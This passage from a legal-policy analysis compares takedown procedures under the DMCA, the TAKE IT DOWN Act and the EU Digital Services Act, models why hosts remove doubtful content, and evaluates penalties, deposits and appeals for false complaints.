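A liability rule that depends on notice is easy to exploit if anyone can send a notice and the host gains little by questioning it. The complaint procedure controls both conditions by setting who may complain, what they must show, how long the host has to decide and what happens to the uploader in the meantime. Drafters usually borrow from three laws that differ widely on these points.

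### Copyright: six elements and a narrow oath

Section 512 of the DMCA requires a takedown notice to contain six elements, or to come close. Goodyear, a legal scholar, lists them in a study of platforms' complaint forms:

1. the signature of someone authorized to act for the copyright owner
2. the work that the material allegedly copies
3. the allegedly infringing material and where to find it
4. the complainant's contact details
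5. a statement that the complainant believes in good faith that nobody authorized the use
6. a statement, under penalty of perjury, that the complainant may act for the owner

If a notice identifies the work, the material and a contact but lacks the rest, the host must promptly contact the sender and try to get the missing details.

Only the sixth element is sworn under penalty of perjury, and it concerns the complainant's authority, not whether copying occurred. Suppose a furniture maker owns the copyright in a photograph of its chair and complains about a rival's photograph of a different chair. The oath is true because the furniture maker owns the right it asserts, but the complaint is false. If the shop's account is right, the perjury penalty would cover the six notices sent in The Dog Book's name, but it would matter only if a prosecutor found the sender and pursued the case.

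The host must tell the uploader about the removal. To get the material back, the uploader must swear, under penalty of perjury, to a good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake, which is more than the complainant swore to. The uploader must also give a name, address and telephone number and accept the jurisdiction of a federal court. The host passes all this to the complainant, who may be using an invented name, and then waits at least ten business days to see whether the complainant sues before restoring anything.

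### Intimate images: 48 hours and no counter-notice

The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) covers online services that mainly offer a forum for user-generated content, and those that regularly publish intimate images without consent. It excludes email and sites that mostly publish material they have selected. The Act therefore probably doesn't cover a shop's own website, but it does cover the shop's Instagram page.

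Only the person in the image, or someone authorized to act for that person, may request removal. The written request needs four elements:

1. a signature
2. enough information for the platform to find the image
3. a brief statement that the person believes in good faith that the image is not consensual, with any information that would help the platform to check
4. contact details

The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies. The law firm Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) warns that nobody yet knows what "reasonable efforts" means. The maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation.

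The Act requires no oath and provides no counter-notice. It also does not require the platform to notify the uploader, though Orrick advises platforms to notify both sides. An uploader can ask the platform to reconsider, but the Act does not require a reply.

According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, a platform that removes a lawful image in good faith is also safe from a lawsuit by the image's creator. The statute is slightly narrower, protecting removals based on facts "from which the unlawful publishing of an intimate visual depiction is apparent". A platform that deleted every reported image without looking at it might therefore struggle to qualify, although few uploaders would have a claim large enough to test this in court.

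The removal duty covers more images than the crime in the same Act. Publishing a real intimate image of an adult is a crime only if, among other conditions, the image is not a matter of public concern and the person did not voluntarily expose in public what it shows. Neither condition applies to a removal request. Somebody who undressed at a protest could ask a social network to remove a news photograph that was legal to publish.

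### Illegal content in the EU: anyone may complain

Article 16 of the DSA requires every host to accept electronic reports of any kind of illegal content from any person or company. A rival may therefore complain openly, in its own name, about a competitor's advertisement. The host's form has to make it easy to provide four things:

1. a sufficiently detailed explanation of why the material is illegal
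2. its exact location, usually a web address
3. the complainant's name and email address, except in reports of certain sexual offenses against children
4. a statement that the complainant believes in good faith that the notice is accurate and complete

The host must decide in a "timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective manner", with no fixed deadline, and tell the complainant the result. A notice gives the host actual knowledge only if a diligent host could see the illegality without a detailed legal examination. This limits the pressure to remove content, because a host that leaves up a hard case does not automatically lose its liability exemption.

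Article 17 requires the host to give the uploader a statement of reasons that covers the facts the host relied on, the legal or contractual ground, any use of automated tools and the ways to challenge the decision. But the host names the complainant only where strictly necessary, so a shop may never learn that a rival reported it. The host also does not have to give reasons for "deceptive high-volume commercial content", a description that could easily fit fifty fake reviews a rival planted.

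Article 22 adds trusted flaggers, organizations whose reports platforms must handle first. A national regulator grants this status to organizations that have relevant expertise and work accurately and objectively, and it can withdraw the status. Wolters and Zuiderveen Borgesius explain that the DSA's duties to handle notices and give reasons for decisions bind all hosts, while its duties concerning trusted flaggers bind only platforms that spread users' material to the public, with an exemption for small firms.

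The DSA requires trusted flaggers to be independent of the platforms, but not of the businesses they report. Its recitals encourage industry associations to apply. An association of established furniture makers could therefore gain priority for its complaints about newcomers. A drafter who copies the idea should bar organizations from using this priority against their members' competitors, or at least make them publish how many of their reports concern those competitors.

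| | DMCA section 512 | TAKE IT DOWN Act | DSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may complain | Copyright owner or agent | Person in the image or agent | Anyone |
| Oath | Covers authority to act | None | None |
| Host's deadline | "Expeditiously" | 48 hours | No fixed number of hours |
| Copies | Those the notice identifies | Known identical copies too | Those the notice identifies |
| What the host must tell the uploader | That it removed the material | Nothing | Its reasons, with exceptions |
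| Way back for lawful material | Counter-notice, then 10–14 business days | None in the Act | Internal complaint, except at small platforms |

### Enforcement since May 2026

The FTC has enforced the removal duty since May 19, 2026. The week before, it reminded 15 companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, of their obligations, and on May 19 it opened a complaints website (FTC, 2026). On May 20 it warned 12 "nudify" sites, which digitally undress people in photographs, that they appeared to be breaking the law, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026).

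Prosecutors have gone further and used the criminal law. In June, *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (TechSpot, 2026) reported the seizure of domains used to publish forged images. NCOSE, a campaign group that lobbied for the Act, identifies them as CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com in *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* and calls the seizures the first under the Act. In September a court sentenced James Strahler to 15 years for crimes that included publishing real and AI-generated sexual images and threatening his victims (Cole, 2026, *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*). The Act's maximum is two years for an offense against an adult and three for one against a minor, so much of that sentence must rest on other charges or several counts.

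None of these cases tested the removal procedure at an ordinary platform. On September 23, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) still invited the public to report platforms that missed the deadline. By early December, there appeared to be no public record of the FTC suing a platform for ignoring a request, and no documented false request.

The lack of documented abuse is weak evidence that abuse is rare, because platforms need not tell uploaders why an image was removed or publish the requests they receive. The FTC accepts complaints on its website about platforms that failed to remove something or have no procedure for requesting removal, but its announcement mentions no way to report a wrongful removal.

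The TAKE IT DOWN Act also works only on hosts that comply with it. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) examined deepfake sites before enforcement began. One site appeared to ignore both copyright and TAKE IT DOWN requests, while another generally complied. False requests will therefore succeed mostly at sites that comply and at mainstream platforms.

### The argument over 48 hours

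The best evidence for a legal deadline comes from an experiment on X. *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online* (Hindi, 2026) describes how Qiwei Li and colleagues posted 50 AI-generated nude images of people who did not exist. Posing as those people, they asked X to remove the images, using its form for nonconsensual nudity for half of them and copyright notices for the other half. X removed all 25 images reported under copyright law within 25 hours and none of the others in three weeks.

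With only 25 images in each group, the true removal rate for X's own form could be as high as about 11%, but sampling error cannot plausibly explain the gap between the groups. Li concludes that X responds to legal pressure and not to its own policies. Victims also have to find the images, document and report them, and start again when they reappear elsewhere. Every extra form makes this work harder, and Li notes that the new law does not make it easier.

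The same experiment supports the critics. X granted 25 copyright requests from fictional people, and the claims themselves were probably invalid, since American law does not protect images that a machine makes without a human author. The images were the researchers' own, so nobody was harmed, but an impostor could have sent the same notices against somebody else's work. Li warned of "collateral damage" from a law that mandates fast removal.

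In *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, the legal scholar Jess Miers (2025) accepts that nonconsensual imagery is a serious harm but calls the Act "a weapon of mass censorship". In CyberScoop's *Here’s how the FTC plans to enforce the Take It Down Act*, Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, welcomes simple reporting forms. But she expects platforms to take down anything they cannot verify within 48 hours, because no single post is worth a $53,000 fine.

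The critics are right that the Act has fewer safeguards than the DMCA, which people already abuse by sending false notices. The Act is narrower, though, because it covers only intimate images published without consent. Moderators can quickly reject a request about a picture that is clearly not intimate, but they cannot tell from an intimate picture whether the person in it consented. The people most exposed to false requests are therefore those who lawfully publish nudity, such as adult performers, artists and some news photographers. A rival performer could get their accounts closed by falsely claiming to be a model in their pictures.

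In the 2004 experiments with lawful texts, eight of twelve hosts acted on baseless copyright complaints. These experiments support the same conclusion, but they are too old and too small to predict what happens now. Nobody appears to have published a similar test of requests under the new Act. A statute could authorize the regulator to run one. Testers would post lawful images with their subjects' consent, send requests that break the rules and count the removals. If a platform wrongly removed about half, a sample of 60 images would measure the rate to within about 13 percentage points.

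### Why a host removes material it doubts is unlawful

A host that cares only about its own losses compares two mistakes. Let p be the probability that the reported material is unlawful, V the host's loss from removing lawful material, and L its liability for leaving unlawful material up. Keeping the material costs the host p × L on average. Removing it costs (1 − p) × V. Removal is cheaper when

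(1 − p) × V < p × L, which rearranges to p > V / (L + V)

The earlier calculation for notice liability counted a post's income as lost even if the post was unlawful. This version counts lost income only from lawful posts, which makes little difference when fines are large. With V = $10 and L = $53,088, the threshold is 10 / 53,098, or about 1 in 5,300.

The result depends heavily on how likely the fine is. The numbers below are illustrative.

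| Situation | V | L | The host removes if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong refusal always brings the full fine | $10 | $53,088 | 0.019%, or 1 in 5,300 |
| The same, with 20 copies each counted as a violation | $10 | $1,061,760 | 0.0009%, or 1 in 106,000 |
| One wrong refusal in 100 brings a fine | $10 | $531 | 1.8% |
| One in 1,000 brings a fine | $10 | $53 | 16% |
| One in 100 brings a fine, and the uploader is a major customer | $5,000 | $531 | 90% |
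| No liability | $10 | $0 | Never |

Lawyers disagree about which row is realistic. The law firm Reed Smith's advice supports the first row: a single complaint is enough to establish a violation if it shows a valid request and an image that is still online. But the Act penalizes a failure to "reasonably comply", which could excuse an honest mistake. The FTC has yet to fine anyone, and until it does, a cautious lawyer will plan for the first row.

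The immunity for good-faith removals keeps V small because the host does not owe the uploader damages. As the fifth row shows, a host will defend a customer worth $5,000 to it against a doubtful complaint. It will remove the content of a customer worth only $10, so a dishonest rival does best by attacking small sellers.

X's behavior fits the model at both extremes. It ignored every request made through its own nudity form, which carried no legal liability, and granted every copyright notice, because ignoring one would have risked its safe harbor. The large platforms' record under Germany's NetzDG fits less well.

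The model leaves out the host's option to investigate. For a host that would otherwise remove the material, even a perfect investigation is worth only (1 − p) × V. With V = $10 and an even chance that the complaint is true, that is $5, or ten minutes of a reviewer's time at $30 an hour. In ten minutes a reviewer can identify a dachshund but can rarely establish whether a performer signed a contract. A complaint with checkable evidence can bring the cost of investigating below $5, so rules about evidence do more for the uploader than a general instruction to investigate carefully.

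The formula also treats each complaint as a separate event, but a host that removes everything on request will attract more false complaints, and p will fall without the host noticing. It ignores the host's concern for its reputation and its option to hide a post for a day when unsure instead of deleting it. Most importantly, it omits the harm to the victim and the uploader, because the host bears neither.

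### What platforms ask when the law is silent

American trademark law gives platforms almost no instructions for handling complaints. Since *Tiffany v. eBay*, a 2010 appeals court ruling, a platform risks liability if it knows of a specific infringing item and fails to remove it, but courts have not specified what a complaint must contain. Goodyear's team studied what 45 large platforms require by reading their policies and filling in their complaint forms without submitting them. Thirty-eight of the platforms published requirements, and together they asked for 39 different pieces of information.

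| What the platform asks for | Platforms out of 38 |
|---|---|
| Contact details | 38 |
| Location of the material | 37 |
| Description of the infringing use | 31 |
| Statement under penalty of perjury that the report is true and authorized | 31 |
| A registered trademark | 16 |
| A signed-in account | 6 |
| Proof that the owner authorized the complaint | 4 |
| Identity document | 2 |

Nearly every platform asks complainants for information that a liar could quickly make up, and very few ask for anything that would stop an impostor. Platforms also tend to copy their direct competitors. For example, all six that require complainants to sign in to an account are online marketplaces.

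The study covers published forms but not their results, so it cannot show which requirements reduce false complaints. The closest evidence is YouTube's much lower abuse rate among approved users, but those users may simply be more honest.

Goodyear also notes that platforms can experiment with trademark forms, but that adding requirements to a copyright form is legally risky because they are expected under the DMCA to accept any notice that substantially contains the six elements. A drafter who lists required elements should therefore state whether hosts may ask for more.

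### Proof of identity

X and AliExpress ask trademark complainants for identity documents. This makes it harder to file complaints under dozens of invented names, as the T-shirt sellers did with their 65 Google accounts, and makes sanctions more likely to reach a real person. But it also deters honest people. A woman reporting a sexual deepfake may not want to send her passport to the site that is showing it.

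The FTC's guidance for businesses asks platforms to accept requests from people without accounts, which makes sense for victims but leaves platforms with only the contact details in the request. A lighter check is to confirm that those details work and to contact the supposed complainant at an address the host already has. In The Dog Book's case, one email to the shop would have shown that it had not sent the complaint against itself.

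Drafters can make the required proof of identity depend on what the complainant wants. A confirmed email address or telephone number should be enough to have one intimate image removed. A company that wants a competitor's listings removed can reasonably be required to prove that it exists and name a responsible person. Before a host counts a request toward closing someone's account, it should verify the complainant's identity, even if the removal itself was urgent.

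### Standing and interest

Standing means having a recognized stake in the matter. The TAKE IT DOWN Act and the DMCA give it only to the obvious victim, either the person in the picture or the owner of the work. That approach does not carry over to fake reviews and false advertisements, which have thousands of victims, each harmed slightly. The person best able to spot the deception is often a competitor, who may know, for example, that an advertised safety certificate does not exist.

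Excluding competitors would lose some of the best complaints, and a rival could easily evade the rule by asking a friend to complain. A better rule would make complainants declare whether they compete with the target or are acting for somebody who does, and would send the declaration to the uploader. Amazon comes closest among the platforms in Goodyear's study, asking whether the complainant sells on its site. Some competitors will lie, but a false answer is much easier to prove later than a bad motive.

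Requiring complainants to hold a registered right, as 16 platforms do, is a clear test, but it puts new businesses at a disadvantage. Goodyear notes that an American trademark application costs $250 or $350 for each class of goods and takes seven and a half months on average, although the law protects some unregistered marks. An established company could therefore complain about a young shop that has no registration and so cannot complain about the company.

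### A statement of facts

A host learns little from a complaint that an advertisement is "misleading under applicable law" unless the complaint includes a fact the host can check without trusting the complainant. For the space heater, the complaint could quote the false claim, name the laboratory mentioned in the advertisement and link to the laboratory's own list of certified products.

Some platforms already ask for facts of this kind. Amazon and Walmart ask whether the complainant has bought the item to test it, and Snapchat requests a link to an example of the genuine product. A statute on AI-generated deception could require similar facts for each type of case. A complaint about a chatbot should include the full log of prompts. A complaint about fake reviews should identify the reviews. If the complainant wants more than their deletion, it should also explain why the target, rather than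 a third party, is likely to have ordered them. A complaint that rests on who published first should cite a record that neither side controls.

Requests about intimate images need a lighter rule. The Act's third element is any relevant information about consent, but a victim can often offer only her statement that she never agreed. If hosts required proof of that, most honest requests would fail. The host can instead hide the image and then ask the uploader for evidence of consent, since a professional performer or photographer usually has a signed release.

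### Deadlines that depend on the harm

The formula for hosts can also help set deadlines if we replace the host's own losses with the harm to the people involved. Let h be the harm that unlawful material does each day it stays up, and w the harm to the uploader each day that lawful material is down. Removing material before hearing the uploader does less harm than waiting if the probability p that it is unlawful is greater than w / (h + w).

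The dollar values in these three cases are illustrative. A sexual deepfake might do $5,000 of harm a day and a wrongful removal $20, so immediate removal is justified when p, the probability that the complaint is valid, exceeds 0.4%, or 1 in 250. An advertisement for an unsafe heater might do $2,000 of harm a day, and losing the listing might cost the seller $200, so the threshold is 9%. Suspicious reviews might cost shoppers $20 a day, and closing the shop's page might cost $200, so the threshold is 91%.

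These figures are guesses, but their order is hard to dispute, and it partly supports both sides of the argument over the 48-hour deadline. Victims are right that intimate images should come down on modest evidence, and they need speed because other sites may copy an image, as they did the advertisement in *Russmedia*. But the same speed would be a mistake for commercial disputes, as critics argue.

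A drafter could therefore keep the 48-hour deadline for intimate images, require hosts to hide dangerous product claims quickly while the seller answers, and have hosts hear from the uploader before acting on ordinary reviews and advertising claims. Five business days would usually be enough for the uploader to reply. Letting the host pause the clock once to ask the complainant a specific question would help with unclear requests. Allowing more than one pause would risk the delays that Li's team found at X.

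Small hosts need separate treatment. The TAKE IT DOWN Act has no exemption for them and also covers nonprofits. A volunteer who runs a forum after work may not see a Friday evening request until Sunday, and will sensibly delete the image without investigating. For anything less urgent than an intimate image, the deadline could start when a small host opens the complaint, with an outer limit of a week.

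### Restoring lawful material

Fast removal does less damage when restoration is also fast. In the earlier worked example, the adversary gained nothing if the target was back within a day and a half. A drafter could require hosts to restore commercial material within one business day of a counter-notice from an uploader whose identity they have verified, unless the complainant answers with new evidence. Fraudulent sellers would use this route too, so the host should be able to hold a seller's payments while it investigates.

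Hosts should not restore intimate images automatically, because an abuser could use that process to get them back online. A human reviewer should first check the uploader's evidence of consent, and the images should stay hidden until the review is over.

Hosts also need protection when they restore content. In Goodyear's study, 17 of the 45 platforms offered a counter-notice for trademark complaints, but of the ten marketplaces, only AliExpress did. He suggests legal risk may be part of the reason, since trademark law, unlike the DMCA, does not shield a platform that puts material back. The TAKE IT DOWN Act also protects platforms that remove content in good faith but has no such protection for restoring it, so a host that reverses a mistaken removal risks the fine again.

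An image can also stay blocked on other platforms after the host that removed it restores it. The FTC recommends hashing, which turns an image into a digital fingerprint so that software can block it if it reappears, and suggests sharing the fingerprints with services such as StopNCII.org so that other platforms can block it too. This spares victims from reporting the same picture repeatedly, but one successful false request could suppress a lawful image on sites that never received a complaint. A statute that encourages shared fingerprints should require a host that restores an image to withdraw the fingerprint it supplied, and require every platform that used the fingerprint to stop blocking the image.

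## Penalties for false complaints and appeals for their targets

Even a careful complaint procedure will let some false complaints through, so a drafter has to decide what happens to the sender and how the target gets its material back. The adversary in the earlier worked example gained $950 before any penalty. A penalty deters that adversary only if its size, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, exceeds $950. Under American copyright law, the chance of having to pay is tiny, and the amount is often small too.

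### Why section 512(f) deters little

The main American penalty for false complaints is section 512(f) of the DMCA. Under its text, as reprinted by the law firm Vondran Legal, anyone who "knowingly materially misrepresents" that material infringes copyright must pay damages, costs and attorneys' fees to those injured when a host relies on the claim and removes the material. The same penalty covers lies in a counter-notice.

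The word "knowingly" is the main obstacle to penalizing false complaints. In 2007 Universal Music had YouTube remove a short home video of Stephanie Lenz's toddler dancing to a Prince song, and Lenz sued. The Ninth Circuit held that Universal had to consider fair use before complaining, but that an honest belief in infringement would protect it even if the belief was unreasonable. Courts can also treat people as knowing a fact if they strongly suspect it and deliberately avoid confirming it, which is called willful blindness. Lenz could not use that theory, according to Justia's *Lenz v. Universal Music*, because she had not shown that Universal believed the video was very probably fair use.

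A recent case from Waltham, Massachusetts, shows how little thought a complainant has to give to fair use to avoid a penalty. Channel 781 News, a group of volunteer journalists, posted clips of city meetings from the local public-access station's recordings. In September 2023 the station complained about fifteen of them. YouTube removed the clips and temporarily disabled the whole channel days before a local election, according to EFF's *Court Rules Against Citizen Journalists in DMCA Takedown Case* (2026). The employee who chose the clips had read an email about fair use and watched a YouTube video about it, and he complained only about clips without editing or commentary.

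On August 18, 2026, a federal judge rejected the journalists' 512(f) claim because the employee had honestly considered the question, even if his analysis was poor. The journalists also argued that the station wanted to censor them, but the judge considered that motive irrelevant, as the law professor Eric Goldman explains in *A 512(f) Case Survived a Motion to Dismiss. Guess What Happened Next*. EFF, which represents the journalists, plans to appeal and argues that a belief should have to be reasonable as well as sincere. The ruling is a natural reading of "knowingly", but it lets a rival prepare a defense in ten minutes by watching a video and writing a memo.

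Three other rulings narrow the remedy further. Goldman reports in *Copyright Takedown Notices May Be Affecting Your Washing Machine Options* that a court held in October 2025 that section 512(f) covers false claims of infringement but not false claims of ownership. A false oath about ownership could still be perjury, but Goldman notes that prosecutors have never brought such a case. Under that ruling, The Dog Book could not sue over the notices falsely naming it as the owner of the pictures. It would have to rely on their other false statement, that its own posts infringed.

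In September 2026 a Texas court ruled that a target can use section 512(f) only to recover money, not to stop further notices. Later that month an Oregon court let an artist proceed with a 512(f) claim against another artist over complaints that allegedly got her work removed from Etsy and her company's online stores suspended. But the judge dismissed her claim for interference with her business because section 512(f) displaces state law on the same subject. The camera seller accused of counterfeiting on Amazon could sue for defamation partly because that complaint did not involve copyright. A drafter who creates a new penalty should therefore state that existing remedies remain available.

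The right to sue over a false complaint helps only if the target can find someone to sue. The T-shirt sellers whom Google sued never appeared in court, and the man who allegedly attacked The Dog Book used a trade name on Telegram. Even a target who finds the sender may lose money by suing. In a 2015 case summarized by the law firm Finnegan, the court awarded a blogger and his host $2,820 for the time they had spent on a false notice, while the attorneys' fees came to $22,264. The defendant never answered the suit, and the fees would have been far higher if he had contested it. Few small shops can afford to pay that much up front and hope to recover it from a stranger.

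### Awards and defeats since 2025

The table shows how some recent 512(f) claims ended.

| Case | Did the defendant contest it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Viral DRM, eight suits (March 2025) | No | $16 in total |
| Imposter Pastor v. Oliver (March 2025) | No | $12,000, plus $34,000 in fees |
| Shaffer v. Kavarnos (August 2025) | Yes | Claim failed at trial |
| Global Brothers v. Golby (October 2025) | Yes | Claim succeeded without a trial |
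| Ningbo Yituo v. GoPlus (October 2025) | Yes | Claim failed |
| Doeman v. George (January 2026) | No | About $19,000 recommended, of $120,000 sought |
| Pandvil v. Pino (March 2026) | No | $501,000, plus $10,000 in fees and costs |
| Channel 781 v. WCAC (August 2026) | Yes | Claim failed before trial |

Every sum in the table came from a default judgment, in which the defendant did not respond and the court heard only one side. *Pandvil* concerned false notices that removed a lucrative island from the game Fortnite. Goldman (2026), in *Does 512(f) Apply Differently to Counternotices Compared to Takedown Notices?*, points out that the court accepted the plaintiff's unchallenged arguments. He also doubts that the winner in *Doeman* will ever collect. Default judgments like these do little to deter other people from sending false notices.

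*Doeman* also shows how hard it is to prove a loss. A singer who had contributed three seconds of vocals to a song claimed to own it, and streaming services received takedown notices. The record label could prove only $360.63 in lost streaming revenue, so nearly all of the recommended award was fees and costs. Viral DRM, a copyright enforcement agency, asked for at least $2,500 in each of its suits over false counter-notices. The judge found no proof of harm and awarded $1 per counter-notice, according to Goldman's *Viral DRM Awarded Damages for Its 512(f) Claims, But At What Cost?*.

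*In 512(f), the “F” Stands for “Futility”* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the claimant in *Shaffer* lost even after persuading the judge that it was a “close case.” The federal trial court, the Southern District of New York, repeated that a sincere belief in infringement protects the sender of a takedown notice.

The penalty may be more dangerous for targets than for complainants. The successful claim in *Global Brothers* was against an uploader who had sent a counter-notice. Two more claims over counter-notices survived early challenges in California in 2026. In one, the court accepted that a lawyer may have acted knowingly because he allegedly sent counter-notices without looking at the videos. Goldman observes that copyright owners send automated notices without looking at anything and that courts have excused them. The rulings are few and their facts differ, but a drafter should apply the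 same standard to both sides.

### How likely a penalty has to be

Dividing the adversary's $950 by the amount of the penalty gives the chance of paying at which the attack stops being profitable.

| What the sender has to pay | Chance of paying that cancels the gain |
|---|---|
| The lost revenue proved in *Doeman* ($361) | None is high enough |
| Twice that amount ($721) | None is high enough |
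| The whole award recommended in *Doeman* ($19,000) | 5% |
| A fixed $25,000 | 3.8% |
| The *Pandvil* award with fees ($511,000) | 0.19% |

For the chance to be 3.8%, roughly one false complaint in 26 would have to end with the sender paying. Nothing in the American record suggests a rate near that. Raising the penalty helps against a company that can pay it, but not against a sender whom nobody can identify.

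### A fixed price: the NO FAKES Act

The proposed NO FAKES Act would give people in the United States a property right in digital replicas of their voice and appearance. The Senate Judiciary Committee advanced it on June 18, 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). The text the committee reported on June 24, available on the government's publishing site, govinfo, addresses several weaknesses of section 512(f).

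A person who knowingly makes a material false statement in a notice would owe $25,000 or actual damages plus costs and attorneys' fees, whichever is greater. The target would no longer need to prove its exact losses. The same penalty would apply to a false counter-notice. The bill also treats failing to consider the relevant questions in good faith as knowingly making a false statement. That would cover a sender who never looked at the material, but probably not the Waltham employee, who did consider the question.

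The bill sets its penalty per notice, however many items the notice lists. Google received an average of 453 requests per copyright notice in 2015, and at that rate a $25,000 penalty works out to about $55 per web address. A sender who targets a rival's whole catalog in one notice would therefore pay less per item than one who sends a separate notice for each.

The bill makes it easier to complain than to reply. A complainant can sign electronically and must swear under penalty of perjury only when acting for someone else. An uploader who wants material restored must sign on paper before a notary, swear to the facts and accept the jurisdiction of a federal court. A right holder can subpoena a host to identify the uploader, but the uploader has no equivalent way to identify a false complainant. The host doesn't have to restore the material, and if it does, it must wait at least 14 days. In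 the worked example, 14 days offline nets the adversary $1,350 before sanctions, so the chance of paying the $25,000 would have to reach 5.4% to cancel that gain.

Changing two provisions would do more than raising the penalty for false complaints. The drafter could let a target who shows a court good grounds obtain the same subpoena as a complainant, and could accept the same kind of signature from both sides.

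### Double damages and abuse of platform rules in China

China's E-Commerce Law, in force since 2019, penalizes malicious complaints more heavily than mistaken ones. Under Article 42, the owner of an intellectual property right can send a marketplace a notice with preliminary evidence, and the marketplace must promptly act on it. A complainant whose mistaken notice harms a seller is liable for the harm under ordinary civil law. A complainant who maliciously sends a wrong notice must pay double damages.

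The Chinese rule is stricter than section 512(f) because it imposes liability for ordinary mistakes, so a seller can recover without proving that the complainant lied. But doubling damages only multiplies the loss a seller can prove, and would have turned the $360.63 in *Doeman* into $721.26. A fixed minimum works better for small targets, and a multiple works better for a large retailer that loses millions. A drafter can provide both and let the court award the larger.

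China also amended its Anti-Unfair Competition Law in 2025, effective October 15. The law now forbids a business to abuse platform rules by making fake purchases, fake reviews or malicious returns against another business, or by getting others to do so. The planted reviews that Zac Plansky reported to Amazon fit this description. American law can punish the person who ordered the reviews for deceiving shoppers, but the Chinese provision treats the framed seller as a victim. That makes it a useful model for planted violations, which penalties for false complaints miss because the complaint is accurate.

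Neither provision removes the need to trace the attack to somebody. The amended law is also little more than a year old, so it is too early to know whether it deters anyone.

### Suspending people who keep complaining

Article 23 of the DSA sets a non-monetary penalty for repeated false complaints. After a warning, an online platform must stop processing notices for a reasonable period from anyone who frequently submits manifestly unfounded ones. The platform must consider the number of bad notices, their share of all the person's notices, how serious the misuse was and, where it can tell, the person's intention. People who frequently upload manifestly illegal content also face suspension. Small platforms are exempt from these rules.

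Suspension takes little effort and does not require a court or the sender's real name. It should work reasonably well against a company that complains under its own name and needs the channel for its genuine complaints, but someone with 65 accounts can simply switch to another one.

The word "manifestly" also limits the penalty for false notices. The DSA's recitals explain that a notice is manifestly unfounded if a layperson could see the problem without any real analysis. A notice from "Elon Musk" about a pharmacy T-shirt meets that test, but a well-written one with a backdated web page attached would not. The penalty also covers only people who send such notices "frequently", so it would miss a rival who sends one devastating complaint.

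The DSA requires platforms to publish how many suspensions they impose, with a separate count for unfounded notices. Like the abuse rates discussed earlier, this count is ambiguous, because a platform with many suspensions may be suspending the same person under different names. Regulators would learn more if platforms published how many suspended complainants came back under a new account.

### Deposits

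Under a deposit system, the complainant pays when filing and gets the money back unless the host or an appeal body finds the complaint false. The host already has the money, so no one has to track down the complainant to collect a penalty.

The deposit would have to exceed $950 to cancel the gain in the worked example, even if somebody always discovered the lie eventually. Few honest complainants could afford that. Small deposits work better against bulk attacks. At $1 per web address, the T-shirt sellers would have had to deposit $117,000 to file the requests that Google traced to them.

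The same one-dollar deposit would heavily burden honest bulk senders. Rights holders reported more than five billion web addresses to Google in 2025. If the host held each deposit for two weeks, senders would have about $190 million tied up at any time. A drafter could let established senders post a single bond instead, and require deposits from other complainants only after, say, their tenth commercial complaint in a month.

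Disputes over internet domain names are the closest working example. A trademark owner who complains normally pays the fee, which is $1,500 for a simple case at the World Intellectual Property Organization, and the website usually stays online until a panel decides. Fiala and Husovec (2022), in *Using experimental evidence to improve delegated enforcement*, cite a count of 700 such decisions, of which the parties took only 5 to court. The losers may have accepted the results, or they may have been unable to afford to go to court. The fee suits companies arguing over a name, but it would be indefensible to charge it to a person asking a site to remove a sexual deepfake.

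### Appeals in the EU

Appeals reduce the adversary's gain by shortening the time the target spends offline. The DSA provides two kinds of appeal, and both bind online platforms except small ones.

Article 20 gives the uploader at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the decision, so the platform cannot leave it entirely to software. If the complaint shows that the removal was wrong, the platform must reverse it without undue delay, but the DSA sets no fixed deadline. A person whose notice the platform rejected can use the same procedure. This is fair to genuine victims, but it also gives a dishonest rival a second attempt, although Article 23 allows platforms to suspend people who abuse appeals.

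Article 21 lets either of them go to an outside body that a national regulator has certified. The service must be free or carry only a nominal fee for the user. If the body decides for the user, the platform pays the body's fees and reimburses the user's reasonable expenses. If the platform wins, the user owes it nothing unless the user acted in manifest bad faith. The body cannot force the platform to comply.

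The European Commission has reported that in the first half of 2025 these bodies overturned platforms' decisions in about half of the disputes they closed involving Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. Outside reviewers therefore regularly disagree with platforms, but the share of all removals that are wrong can't be inferred from these cases, because people appeal the decisions they feel surest are wrong and only a tiny share of decisions reaches such a body.

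Delay is the bigger problem for a business. The outside body normally has 90 days to decide. If the shop stayed offline that long, the adversary in the worked example would gain $8,850 after subtracting the original sanction risk, more than ten times the gain from ten days. An outside appeal can restore a journalist's channel, but a shop hit by a false complaint in the first week of December needs the one-day restoration already suggested for verified uploaders.

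### An experiment in making hosts pay for mistakes

Lenka Fiala, an economist, and Martin Husovec, a legal scholar, tested whether a paid appeal improves decisions. They ran a game with 148 students at Tilburg University in the Netherlands in 2018 and 2019. One student in each pair played the host and the other the uploader, although the instructions used neutral names. The host received a maze in place of a takedown notice and had 15 seconds to decide whether it had a solution. "Yes" stood for removing the material and "no" for keeping it. Half of the mazes had a solution. The uploader had 30 seconds with the same maze.

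The payoffs copied the incentives of notice and takedown. Both players started each round with 10 tokens. A removal cost the uploader 4 tokens, whether it was right or wrong, and cost the host nothing. Each time the host wrongly kept something, it ran an extra 10% risk of losing all its earnings from that set of five rounds. An uploader could pay 2 tokens to object, but only a quarter of objections, chosen at random, reached the host, which could reject them.

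Seventy-two students played only this version. The other 76 later played one with an outside appeal. After a failed objection, the uploader could pay 5 tokens to appeal to a body that always gave the correct answer. An uploader who won received 8 tokens from the host and got the lost 4 back. Objecting and appealing cost 7 tokens in total and winning brought 12, so an uploader who expected the host to reject the objection should have objected only when at least 58% sure of winning the appeal. These payoffs deter frivolous appeals without a separate penalty.

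| | No outside appeal | Outside appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Host's first decision wrong | 42% | 37% |
| Removals to which the uploader objected | 12% | 44% |
| Final outcome correct | 58% | 75% |
| Host's average earnings per round | 9.44 tokens | 8.22 tokens |
| Uploader's average earnings per round | 7.24 tokens | 8.19 tokens |

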